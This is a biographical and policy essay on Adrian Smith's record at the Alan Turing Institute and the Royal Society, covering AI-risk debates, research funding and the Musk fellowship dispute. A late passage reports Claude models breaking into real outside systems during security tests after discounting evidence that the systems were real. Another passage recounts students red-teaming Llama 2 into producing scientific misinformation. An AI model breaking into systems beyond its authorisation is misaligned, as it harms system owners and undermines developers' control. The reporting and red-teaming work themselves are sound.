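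During the pandemic the institute and the Royal Statistical Society, which Smith had once led, set up a Health Data Lab. It brought together experts from across the country to develop statistical and machine learning methods to help answer the government's questions about COVID-19. EPSRC's reviewers later cited it as an example of work that would have been hard to do elsewhere or with ordinary research grants.

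From November 2020 Smith was also president of the Royal Society, and he held both posts until he left the institute in September 2023. He also sat on the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government. His overlapping roles made it easier to coordinate the three bodies, but ministers got fewer independent views on AI than they might have expected from three organisations.

His last major piece of work at the Alan Turing Institute was its new strategy, *Turing 2.0*, published in March 2023. It reorganised the institute's research around three "grand challenges": health, the environment, and defence and national security.

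### How critics and reviewers judged it

The harshest criticism came three months later in *A New National Purpose* (2023), in which Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, proposed a new national AI laboratory. According to Times Higher Education, they wrote that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" and that the government should wind down its functions. Muffett (2025), in *How not to build an AI Institute*, quotes their further claim that existing government channels had "failed to anticipate the trajectory of progress". The obvious example of such progress was large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

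Britain's advisers had noticed large language models by 2022, despite the charge that they missed them altogether. The AI Council, on which Smith sat, urged the government in *The UK Large Language Models Opportunity* (2022) to build a national capability in them, and warned that Britain would otherwise hand "a strategically significant technology" to overseas companies. A longer Council memo describes a programme in which the institute was already discussing such models with public and private partners. They had concluded that the country needed a large computing resource, a research effort and more training. The Council wrote as a group, so nobody can tell how much of this came from Smith.

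But the institute was slow to respond to large language models. OpenAI released GPT-3, which could write fluent text, in 2020. The institute announced a research stream on the foundations of AI only in 2022–23, and held its symposium on these models in February 2023, after ChatGPT had made them famous. It had stood down its independent scientific advisory board in 2021–22, planning to reconstitute it after the new strategy, but had not done so by March 2023. Outside scientists might have pressed it to move sooner. Its core grant of £15 million was too small for it to compete with the leading companies at building the largest models, but studying the models and warning about them would have taken far less money.

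After the Blair and Hague report, the institute's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, and its director of foundational AI, Michael Wooldridge, wrote about a British-owned AI capability in their editorial *A sovereign AI capability for the UK* (2023). The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Smith's successor, Jean Innes, appeared before a House of Lords inquiry into large language models on 12 September.

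EPSRC's five-year review was more favourable and much more thorough. A panel under Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, interviewed Smith, his staff, partners and outsiders between May and December 2023. It found "strong evidence" of high-quality research with real impact, and recommended that public funding continue at no less than £15 million a year. It set four conditions: new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out, and a five-year financial plan.

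Governance was the most pressing problem. Under the 2015 founding agreement, every board member had a veto, and the founding universities still held great power although they no longer gave core funding. Some academics elsewhere saw the institute as a rival for grants. Some government departments trusted its advice, while others found it too slow.

Smith inherited the vetoes, and the panel also found that EPSRC had made planning difficult by recently paying the core grant one year at a time. His management was more directly responsible for other faults. Staff did not complete timesheets consistently, so auditors could not confirm that the salaries charged to some grants matched the hours worked. The panel struggled to work out how the institute had used its core grant. The institute had just published a strategy for the next five years, but the panel received no financial projections for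 that period and could not tell from the strategy which existing projects would stop. Overall, the review describes an institute with good researchers and weak central planning.

Innes replied that the institute was already dealing with the conditions and had rewritten its constitution. In 2024 the government gave the institute £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum.

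### After Smith

The institute's worst troubles came after he left. In late 2024 it opened a redundancy consultation that affected about 140 of its 440 staff, and 93 employees signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, demanded that it focus on defence, and employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported that Innes announced her departure that September.

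Smith's strategy had made defence one of three priorities, but Kyle and the later board decided to put it ahead of the other two. Some causes of the financial strain do date from Smith's time. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows income above spending in each of his last three full financial years. In 2023–24, the year he left, government grants fell from £32.1 million to £21.9 million, and the institute spent about £8 million more than it received. The end of AI for Science and Government probably explains much of the fall. The institute had known since 2018 when that money would run out, which makes the missing financial projections harder to excuse.

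In 2026 a UKRI review recommended that the Alan Turing Institute adopt a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and bring back external scientific advice, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'*. George Williamson, who had run the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, became chief executive that year and made national resilience the main focus. By the end of November a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

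### Smith on the risks of AI

In his foreword to the March 2023 strategy, Smith named overpromises, misleading claims, bias, lack of transparency and misuse as problems with AI. He wanted researchers to solve them before releasing the technology. He did not mention existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

In early November, Smith attended the government's international AI Safety Summit as president of the Royal Society. It was held at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others had broken German codes in the Second World War. In an article afterwards, Smith acknowledged that senior researchers, including some of the Society's own Fellows, had warned of existential risk. He called for people "to separate reality from the hype" because he thought the hype could distract them from problems already known to need attention. He listed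 digital privacy, bias in decision-making tools, online misinformation and the effects of AI on work, which he called near-term risks.

The Society had held its own meeting on these risks in the week before the summit, as an official preliminary event. Ministers, scientists and technology experts discussed which near-term risks were likely to occur. In the afternoon, postgraduate students in health and climate science took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which they deliberately tried to make an AI system misbehave. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams of Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. Within a few hours, the students had got Llama 2, Meta's freely available model, to produce false and misleading scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19.

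The students were scientists, not security specialists, so the exercise is good evidence that the safeguards on that model were weak. It provides much less evidence about the harm that would follow, because it did not test whether false claims would reach people and persuade them.

In his *Anniversary Day Address 2023*, on 30 November, Smith said that misinformation posed a real threat to democracy, with elections due in many countries, but added, "We do not know how dangerous". He cited the Society's 2022 finding that only about 1 person in 20 disputed the scientific position on the safety of COVID vaccines and on human-caused climate change. He still thought the threat deserved watching because AI was developing so quickly.

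In 2024 the Society published *Science in the Age of AI*, a report on how researchers use AI. Smith summarised its recommendations in his address that November. The Society wanted more researchers to have access to AI infrastructure, and wanted the tools to be easy to use. It also called for open science, in which researchers share their work so that others can check and build on it, and for oversight to keep the uses of AI ethical. Smith said that AI could serve scientists as a tutor, a peer or an assistant. He had strong recent examples in that year's Nobel prizes. Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize for work on neural networks, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins.

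In the same speech he returned to existential risk, this time without mentioning hype. He said that some Fellows believed AI threatened humanity's existence, while others believed its benefits would be "many, varied and rich". He took their disagreement as a sign of the uncertainty at the frontier of research, and said the Society could help by bringing people together and hosting open debate based on evidence. This position better suited the president of a divided academy, but it left his own view of the risk unclear.

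A person can also hold both of the beliefs Smith contrasted, expecting great benefits from AI while thinking it might kill everyone. Hassabis runs the company that built AlphaFold, and in May 2023 he and Hinton signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Smith did not discuss AI in his farewell address in November 2025.

### The distraction argument

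The argument Smith made after Bletchley depends on three assumptions:

1. Near-term harms are known, while existential risk is speculative.
2. Attention to existential risk takes attention away from near-term harms.
3. When the two compete, the known harms should come first.

Some near-term harms are well documented, such as the lower accuracy of commercial facial recognition systems on women of colour. But the harm the Society chose to test was misinformation, and Smith said within weeks that nobody knew how dangerous it was, though he still wanted action on it. If a threat of unknown size can deserve attention, uncertainty alone is a poor reason to give existential risk less attention.

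The size of the possible loss matters too. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive would amount to about 8 million expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify serious work on the problem. Someone could reply that 1 in 1,000 is far too high, or that no one has good grounds for any figure. But Smith had spent his scientific career showing how to put probabilities on unknown quantities, and in these speeches he gave no probability for existential risk and did not explain why.

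Some evidence supports the idea that existential risk was crowding out other concerns. A House of Lords committee concluded in early 2024 that the government's focus had "skewed too far towards a narrow view of AI safety", though the committee mainly worried that Britain would miss the opportunities of large language models and come to depend on foreign companies. At the summit, however, alarm about existential risk seems to have helped draw attention to near-term risks. By Smith's account, the government made the Society's meeting on near-term risks part of the official programme, a cabinet minister came, and the meeting's conclusions fed into the discussions at Bletchley. He was also pleased that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in autumn 2023, emphasised red teaming and privacy technology.

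The usual reply to the distraction argument is that people can work on both kinds of risk, often with the same tools. Red teaming can show whether a model will write medical misinformation, as well as whether it will help with a cyberattack or try to escape human control. Hinton holds this view. In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, less than two weeks after Smith's address, he asked governments to act urgently on surveillance, cybercrime and other short-term risks, then warned that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. But budgets are finite, and an expert on discrimination in hiring can't easily switch to studying loss of control. Smith's warning would therefore be reasonable wherever one kind of work was displacing the other, but he gave no example of this.

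Events in 2026 have made the line between the two kinds of risk harder to draw. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and nothing in the cases comes close to human extinction, but they are real examples of AI systems acting outside the limits their developers intended. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed an international compact that would also cover incident reporting and independent checks. Some people remain sceptical, including Williamson, the present head of Smith's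 old institute. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports that Williamson said in October he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities of human extinction that some people in the industry give. He may be right about those figures, but loss of control no longer falls only on the speculative side of Smith's distinction.

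## President of the Royal Society: research policy and the Musk dispute

The Royal Society dates from 1660 and has about 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members. It honours scientists by electing them, funds research, publishes journals and advises governments. The Fellows choose its governing Council from among themselves, according to the Society's *Trustees’ report and financial statements 2024–2025*. The president chairs the Council for five years and speaks for the Society in public. Ministers usually listen to the president but are not obliged to act on the advice.

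The Fellows elected Smith in a ballot, and the Council confirmed the result on 5 May 2020 (Royal Society, 2020). He took office on 30 November, during the Covid pandemic.

In his first interview as president, which made the front page of *The Times*, Smith objected to ministers defending their decisions by saying that they were "just following the science". He recalled in his *Anniversary Day Address 2025* that ministers had been treating science as "some sort of magic shield", when the real challenge was to understand how much about the new virus was uncertain.

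Even with perfect knowledge of the virus, ministers would still have had to make value judgements. In the decision theory that Smith and Bernardo set out in *Bayesian Theory*, a choice depends on how probable each outcome is and how much one values it. Data help only with the probabilities. Scientists can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but they can't work out from the data how many days of schooling it is worth losing to prevent them.

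Smith drew the same line between scientific evidence and policy for the Society. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *One-off evidence session with Sir Adrian Smith* (2025), he said that science could describe the effects of global warming but could not settle the policy on gas boilers. He said the Society should never cross that line, though he admitted it was "fuzzy". The Society campaigned for particular policies on research budgets, visa fees and school mathematics throughout his presidency. It had expertise in all three subjects, but it also stood to benefit from the policies it sought on budgets and visas.

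### Research money, Horizon Europe and visas

Public spending on research grew a lot in cash terms while Smith was president. In his *Anniversary Day Address 2022*, he welcomed the government's commitment to raise it from £14.8 billion in 2021–22 to £20 billion in 2024–25, a rise of 35 per cent. Spending had reached £20 billion by 2025. But he noted that this total included about £2 billion a year for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Without that, the rise is about 22 per cent, before allowing for high inflation.

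Smith counted the increase among the "wins" of his presidency, but the Society can't claim much of the credit. In March 2020, before he took office, the government had promised £22 billion a year by 2024–25. Universities and companies were also lobbying for more money. At most, the Society helped protect an increase that ministers had promised and then scaled back.

In 2024 Smith pointed out that Britain still ranked 11th among the mostly rich countries of the OECD for research spending as a share of GDP, behind Belgium, Austria and Finland. He wanted budgets set for ten years at a time, and the turnover of ministers supported his case, since he had introductory meetings with six science ministers in five years. He welcomed the £86 billion for research in the 2025 spending review, but by June 2026 the Science Council (2026), whose member bodies support more than 330,000 scientists, was objecting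 to proposed real-terms cuts in parts of the research budget.

The longest campaign was over Horizon Europe, which countries outside the EU can pay to join as associates. Britain and the EU agreed on Christmas Eve 2020 that Britain would join this way. The European Commission then refused to ratify the arrangement until the two sides settled their disputes over Northern Ireland and French fishing rights.

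In 2019, while running the Alan Turing Institute, Smith reviewed international research funding for the government with Graeme Reid, a professor of science and research policy at University College London. They advised ministers that if Britain stayed out, they should protect the money that would have gone to European programmes, stabilise the research that depended on it, and create new schemes for fellowships and international collaboration.

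He returned to this in his *Anniversary Day Address 2021*. The government had set aside about £15 billion over seven years for association, and had guaranteed that the money would stay in research if association failed. Smith said that most scientists still wanted to join, but that researchers now had two options of equal cost and the government should work with them on a "Plan B". Planning an alternative was sensible, because research groups can't wait indefinitely to learn whether they will have money. It also carried some risk, since a well-funded alternative made it easier for ministers to abandon association. A year later he said, "It is time to get association done," and warned that the delay might do irreparable damage.

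Association came in 2023, after the UK and the EU settled their dispute over Northern Ireland that February and then agreed on Britain's payments. The Society could do little about either. Smith told the Lords committee that he "would not say that we won that argument", though he thought its logic had eventually prevailed. Less than three months later he told the Fellows that the Society had been "relentless" and its influence "important". His answer to the peers fits the evidence better, though steady pressure from scientists probably made it harder for ministers to give up on association.

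Some ministers had worried that British researchers would rejoin and then fail to win grants. Smith told the committee that they won £635 million in the first year, more than anyone else. That is under a third of the roughly £2 billion a year the government had budgeted, but researchers who have been shut out need time to build up bids, and part of the value of association is working with European colleagues.

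The Society failed to bring down visa costs for researchers. In 2023 Smith complained that researchers coming to Britain faced upfront costs up to ten times those in other leading science nations. By 2024 he put the costs at 17 times the average in such countries, with a Global Talent Visa costing almost £6,000 per applicant, and called this "a punitive tax on talent". He blamed the government, saying that its science department tried to attract people while the Home Office tried to put them off. His successor, Paul Nurse, was still complaining about the fees in December 2025, according to the Royal Society's *New President speaks out on challenges to science* (2025).

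The Society's best claim to success is the Faraday Discovery Fellowships, which support mid-career researchers. The Society had grants for people starting out and for established professors, but little in between. It asked for such a scheme in its submission to the 2021 spending review, and in November 2023 the chancellor gave it a £250 million endowment to run one. A grant to the Society for a scheme it had specifically requested is much better evidence of its influence than a rise in the whole research budget. The Society chose the first seven researchers in August 2025, and each will receive up to £8 million over ten years (Royal Society, 2025).

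The Society found another use for the scheme after cuts to American science, which Elon Musk, one of its Fellows, was helping to make. It launched a £30 million package that included a faster route for researchers from abroad, with up to £4 million for each researcher over five years. The first three recipients were due to start in summer 2026, according to the Royal Society's *Leaders in black hole imaging, glaciology and human development come to UK* (2025).

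### The complaints about Elon Musk

The Society elected Elon Musk a Fellow in 2018 for his achievements in space travel and electric cars. In early August 2024, during riots in several English towns, 74 Fellows wrote to Smith questioning whether Musk was "a fit and proper person" to hold the honour. They said he had used X, the social network he owns, to make divisive statements that inflamed racist violence. Someone leaked the letter to *The Guardian*. The Council consulted a lawyer, who concluded that Musk had not broken the Society's code of conduct.

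Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford neuroscientist who had signed the letter, thought the Council had been wrong to ask a lawyer. In *Why I have resigned from Royal Society* (2024), she wrote that anyone unsure about doing the right thing can easily find a lawyer to advise against it. She and others then assembled more evidence, including a 2022 post in which Musk wrote "My pronouns are Prosecute/Fauci", aimed at Anthony Fauci, the American government scientist who had become a target for opponents of Covid vaccines. Bishop also cited Musk's posts about vaccines and climate change, and the secrecy around his company Neuralink's first human trial of a brain implant.

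She resigned that November. The code required her to treat other members "collegially and with courtesy", and she wasn't willing to treat Musk that way. She also noted that the Society had reportedly expelled nobody for more than 150 years, and suspected that its rules made expulsion almost impossible.

The Council had adopted the code in February 2022, under Smith. The Royal Society's *Code of Conduct and Disciplinary Regulations* forbids Fellows to do anything that would undermine its mission or "bring the Society into disrepute". The code also covers what they say in a personal capacity and what they do in other jobs. A complaint goes through several stages:

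1. The president appoints an officer to investigate. If the officer finds no case to answer, the president must agree before the matter ends there.
2. Otherwise a committee of at least five Council members holds a hearing and decides on the balance of probabilities.
3. The Council chooses the penalty, which can be an apology, a written warning or a requirement to resign. The Fellow can appeal.

Both sides can find support in these rules. They clearly cover conduct outside research, and they allow penalties much milder than expulsion. But they define misconduct as behaviour that the Council, "in its reasonable discretion", considers seriously harmful to the Society's reputation or interests, so the Council could dislike what a Fellow had done and still properly decide that it was not misconduct.

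On 11 February 2025 Stephen Curry, an emeritus professor of biology, sent Smith *An open letter to the President of the Royal Society* (2025). Curry cited a post in which Musk had called Jess Phillips, a British minister, a "rape genocide apologist". He also pointed to Musk's new role leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in the Trump administration, which was trying to cut research funding and censor research on climate and diversity. By 3 March, 3,494 people had signed the letter and a second Fellow had resigned.

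Two weeks after the letter, the Society responded with *Science under threat* (2025), a statement about attacks on research and about online platforms that gave "free rein to harmful misinformation", which named nobody. Some Fellows wanted much more, and Geoffrey Hinton called for Musk's expulsion because of "the huge damage he is doing to scientific institutions in the US", as Hogg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk labels Geoffrey Hinton ‘carelessly ignorant, cruel’*. Musk replied that only "craven, insecure fools" cared about memberships, but also asked which of his actions needed correcting. Fiona Fox, a Fellow and the head of the Science Media Centre, feared for openness in American science but did not sign Curry's letter or support expulsion.

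More than 150 Fellows, less than a tenth of the membership, met on 3 March. They made no decision about Musk, according to Times Higher Education's *Elon Musk survives Royal Society expulsion bid* (2025). The Royal Society (2025) said afterwards that the Fellows were united in wanting it to do more to defend science, and again did not mention Musk.

Later that month Smith told the Fellows in a confidential letter that the Council would not start disciplinary proceedings. He wrote that judging the acceptability of Fellows' "views and actions", especially political ones, "could do more harm than good". Times Higher Education's *Royal Society condemned over inaction on Elon Musk fellowship* (2025) reported Bishop's response, in which she compared the Society to someone "handing out bandages to people who are being savaged by your pet dog".

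Nurse, then president-elect, wrote privately to Musk about the scientists' concerns and suggested that he resign his fellowship, but received no reply. In June, the chemist Andrea Sella returned the Faraday Prize that the Society had given him in 2014. In *Conduct Unbecoming* (2025), Curry called on the Society to publish the correspondence and revise its code.

In September Musk spoke by video to a London rally organised by the far-right campaigner Tommy Robinson. He told the crowd that "violence is coming to you" and "you either fight back or you die", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society will not expel Musk over anti-immigration comments* (2025). The Council discussed the speech on 1 October. That day Smith published *A statement from the President of the Royal Society* (2025), the Society's first public statement on the affair to criticise Musk by name. He called the speech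 an example of "the language of violence" and of division, and said the Society rejected both. But he repeated that it was not the Society's role "to police the personal political opinions of individual Fellows". Ben Goldsborough, a Labour MP, accused the Society of "turning a blind eye to political violence".

### Opinions and conduct

Smith was right that the Society should not punish Fellows for their opinions. Fellows disagree about politics, and a Council that punished one Fellow's views would soon face demands to punish others. Expelling Musk, a prominent ally of the American president, could also have convinced many people that scientists were just another political faction, when American scientists needed support from across the political spectrum.

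But the critics were mostly complaining about conduct. In *A year of inaction* (2026), Curry set aside the charges that might look partisan and kept three. The first was that Musk had removed the teams that countered deceptive material on X and become a major source of misinformation there. The second was that he had played a leading role at DOGE in chaotic and sometimes unlawful damage to American research agencies. The third was that he had boasted of defunding USAID, the American aid agency, a cut that a study in *The Lancet* projected could lead to up to 14 million deaths by 2030. In his March letter, Smith had referred to both "views and actions" but had not explained why a rule against policing opinions should also protect actions.

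The cuts did the most harm, but they are the hardest of these charges to discipline anyone for, because elected governments decide what to spend on research. Smith said in his farewell address that the Society had no business telling another country's government how to spend its money. Curry accepted that governments may cut budgets, but objected that these cuts were chaotic, ideological and made without evidence. He may well be right, but a disciplinary committee in London would have struggled to say so without also judging the Trump administration.

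The personal attacks are a stronger case, partly because of Smith's own 2021 address. In it he promised "openness of debate" and, within the law, openness of expression. He said nobody should have to respect every view, because robust challenge is "the lifeblood of the scientific method". But he also said the Society should insist on "courteous and tolerant behaviour towards individuals" with whom Fellows disagreed about science.

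By that standard Musk was free to say what he liked about immigration policy, but not to call for Fauci's prosecution, because that was an attack on a scientist during an argument about a pandemic. His insult to Phillips was at least as harsh, but it had nothing to do with science, so Smith's wording did not cover it, although the code did. In October, more than a year after the 74 Fellows first complained, Smith came closer to his 2021 standard by saying that the Society "can and will criticise" Fellows who act against tolerance, courtesy and respect.

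Smith's concern about doing more harm than good applied mainly to expulsion, and much less to a written warning or a published explanation of why Musk had not broken the code. Musk could have ignored a warning, leaving the Council to choose between a harsher penalty and looking powerless. An explanation carried little such risk, and would have made clear to the other Fellows what the code required of them.

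Nurse, who succeeded Smith in December 2025, defended the decision on broader grounds. By January 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised images of people, including children. Nurse told the *Financial Times* that the images were "a disgrace" but that the Society should not start "making judgments" about Fellows' "character and behaviour". He would expel people only for faulty or fraudulent science. He said that Isaac Newton, a former president, was "a very nasty piece of work" and that he was sure the Society had included murderers.

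Curry replied in *Critique of comments by the President of the Royal Society* (2026) that a society with a code of conduct has already agreed to judge behaviour. This is a good answer, because the Society's regulations list harassment, and any crime that leads to three months or more in prison, as possible misconduct. A murderer could therefore face expulsion today, whatever happened in Newton's time. Nurse's test also leaves open Bishop's complaint about secrecy in research at Musk's company Neuralink. Although secrecy isn't fraud, it is a matter of research conduct, which Nurse thinks the Society should judge.

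Nurse's view would be easier to defend if the Council narrowed the code to match it. Curry instead wants to add rules for Fellows who move from science into activities "divorced from evidence and truth-telling", while protecting political disagreement and honest debate. Those rules would be hard to write because someone would have to decide which false claims were honest mistakes. On 11 February 2026, a year after Curry's open letter, Musk was still a Fellow, and Curry was still waiting for the Society to revise the code or explain why Musk had not broken it.
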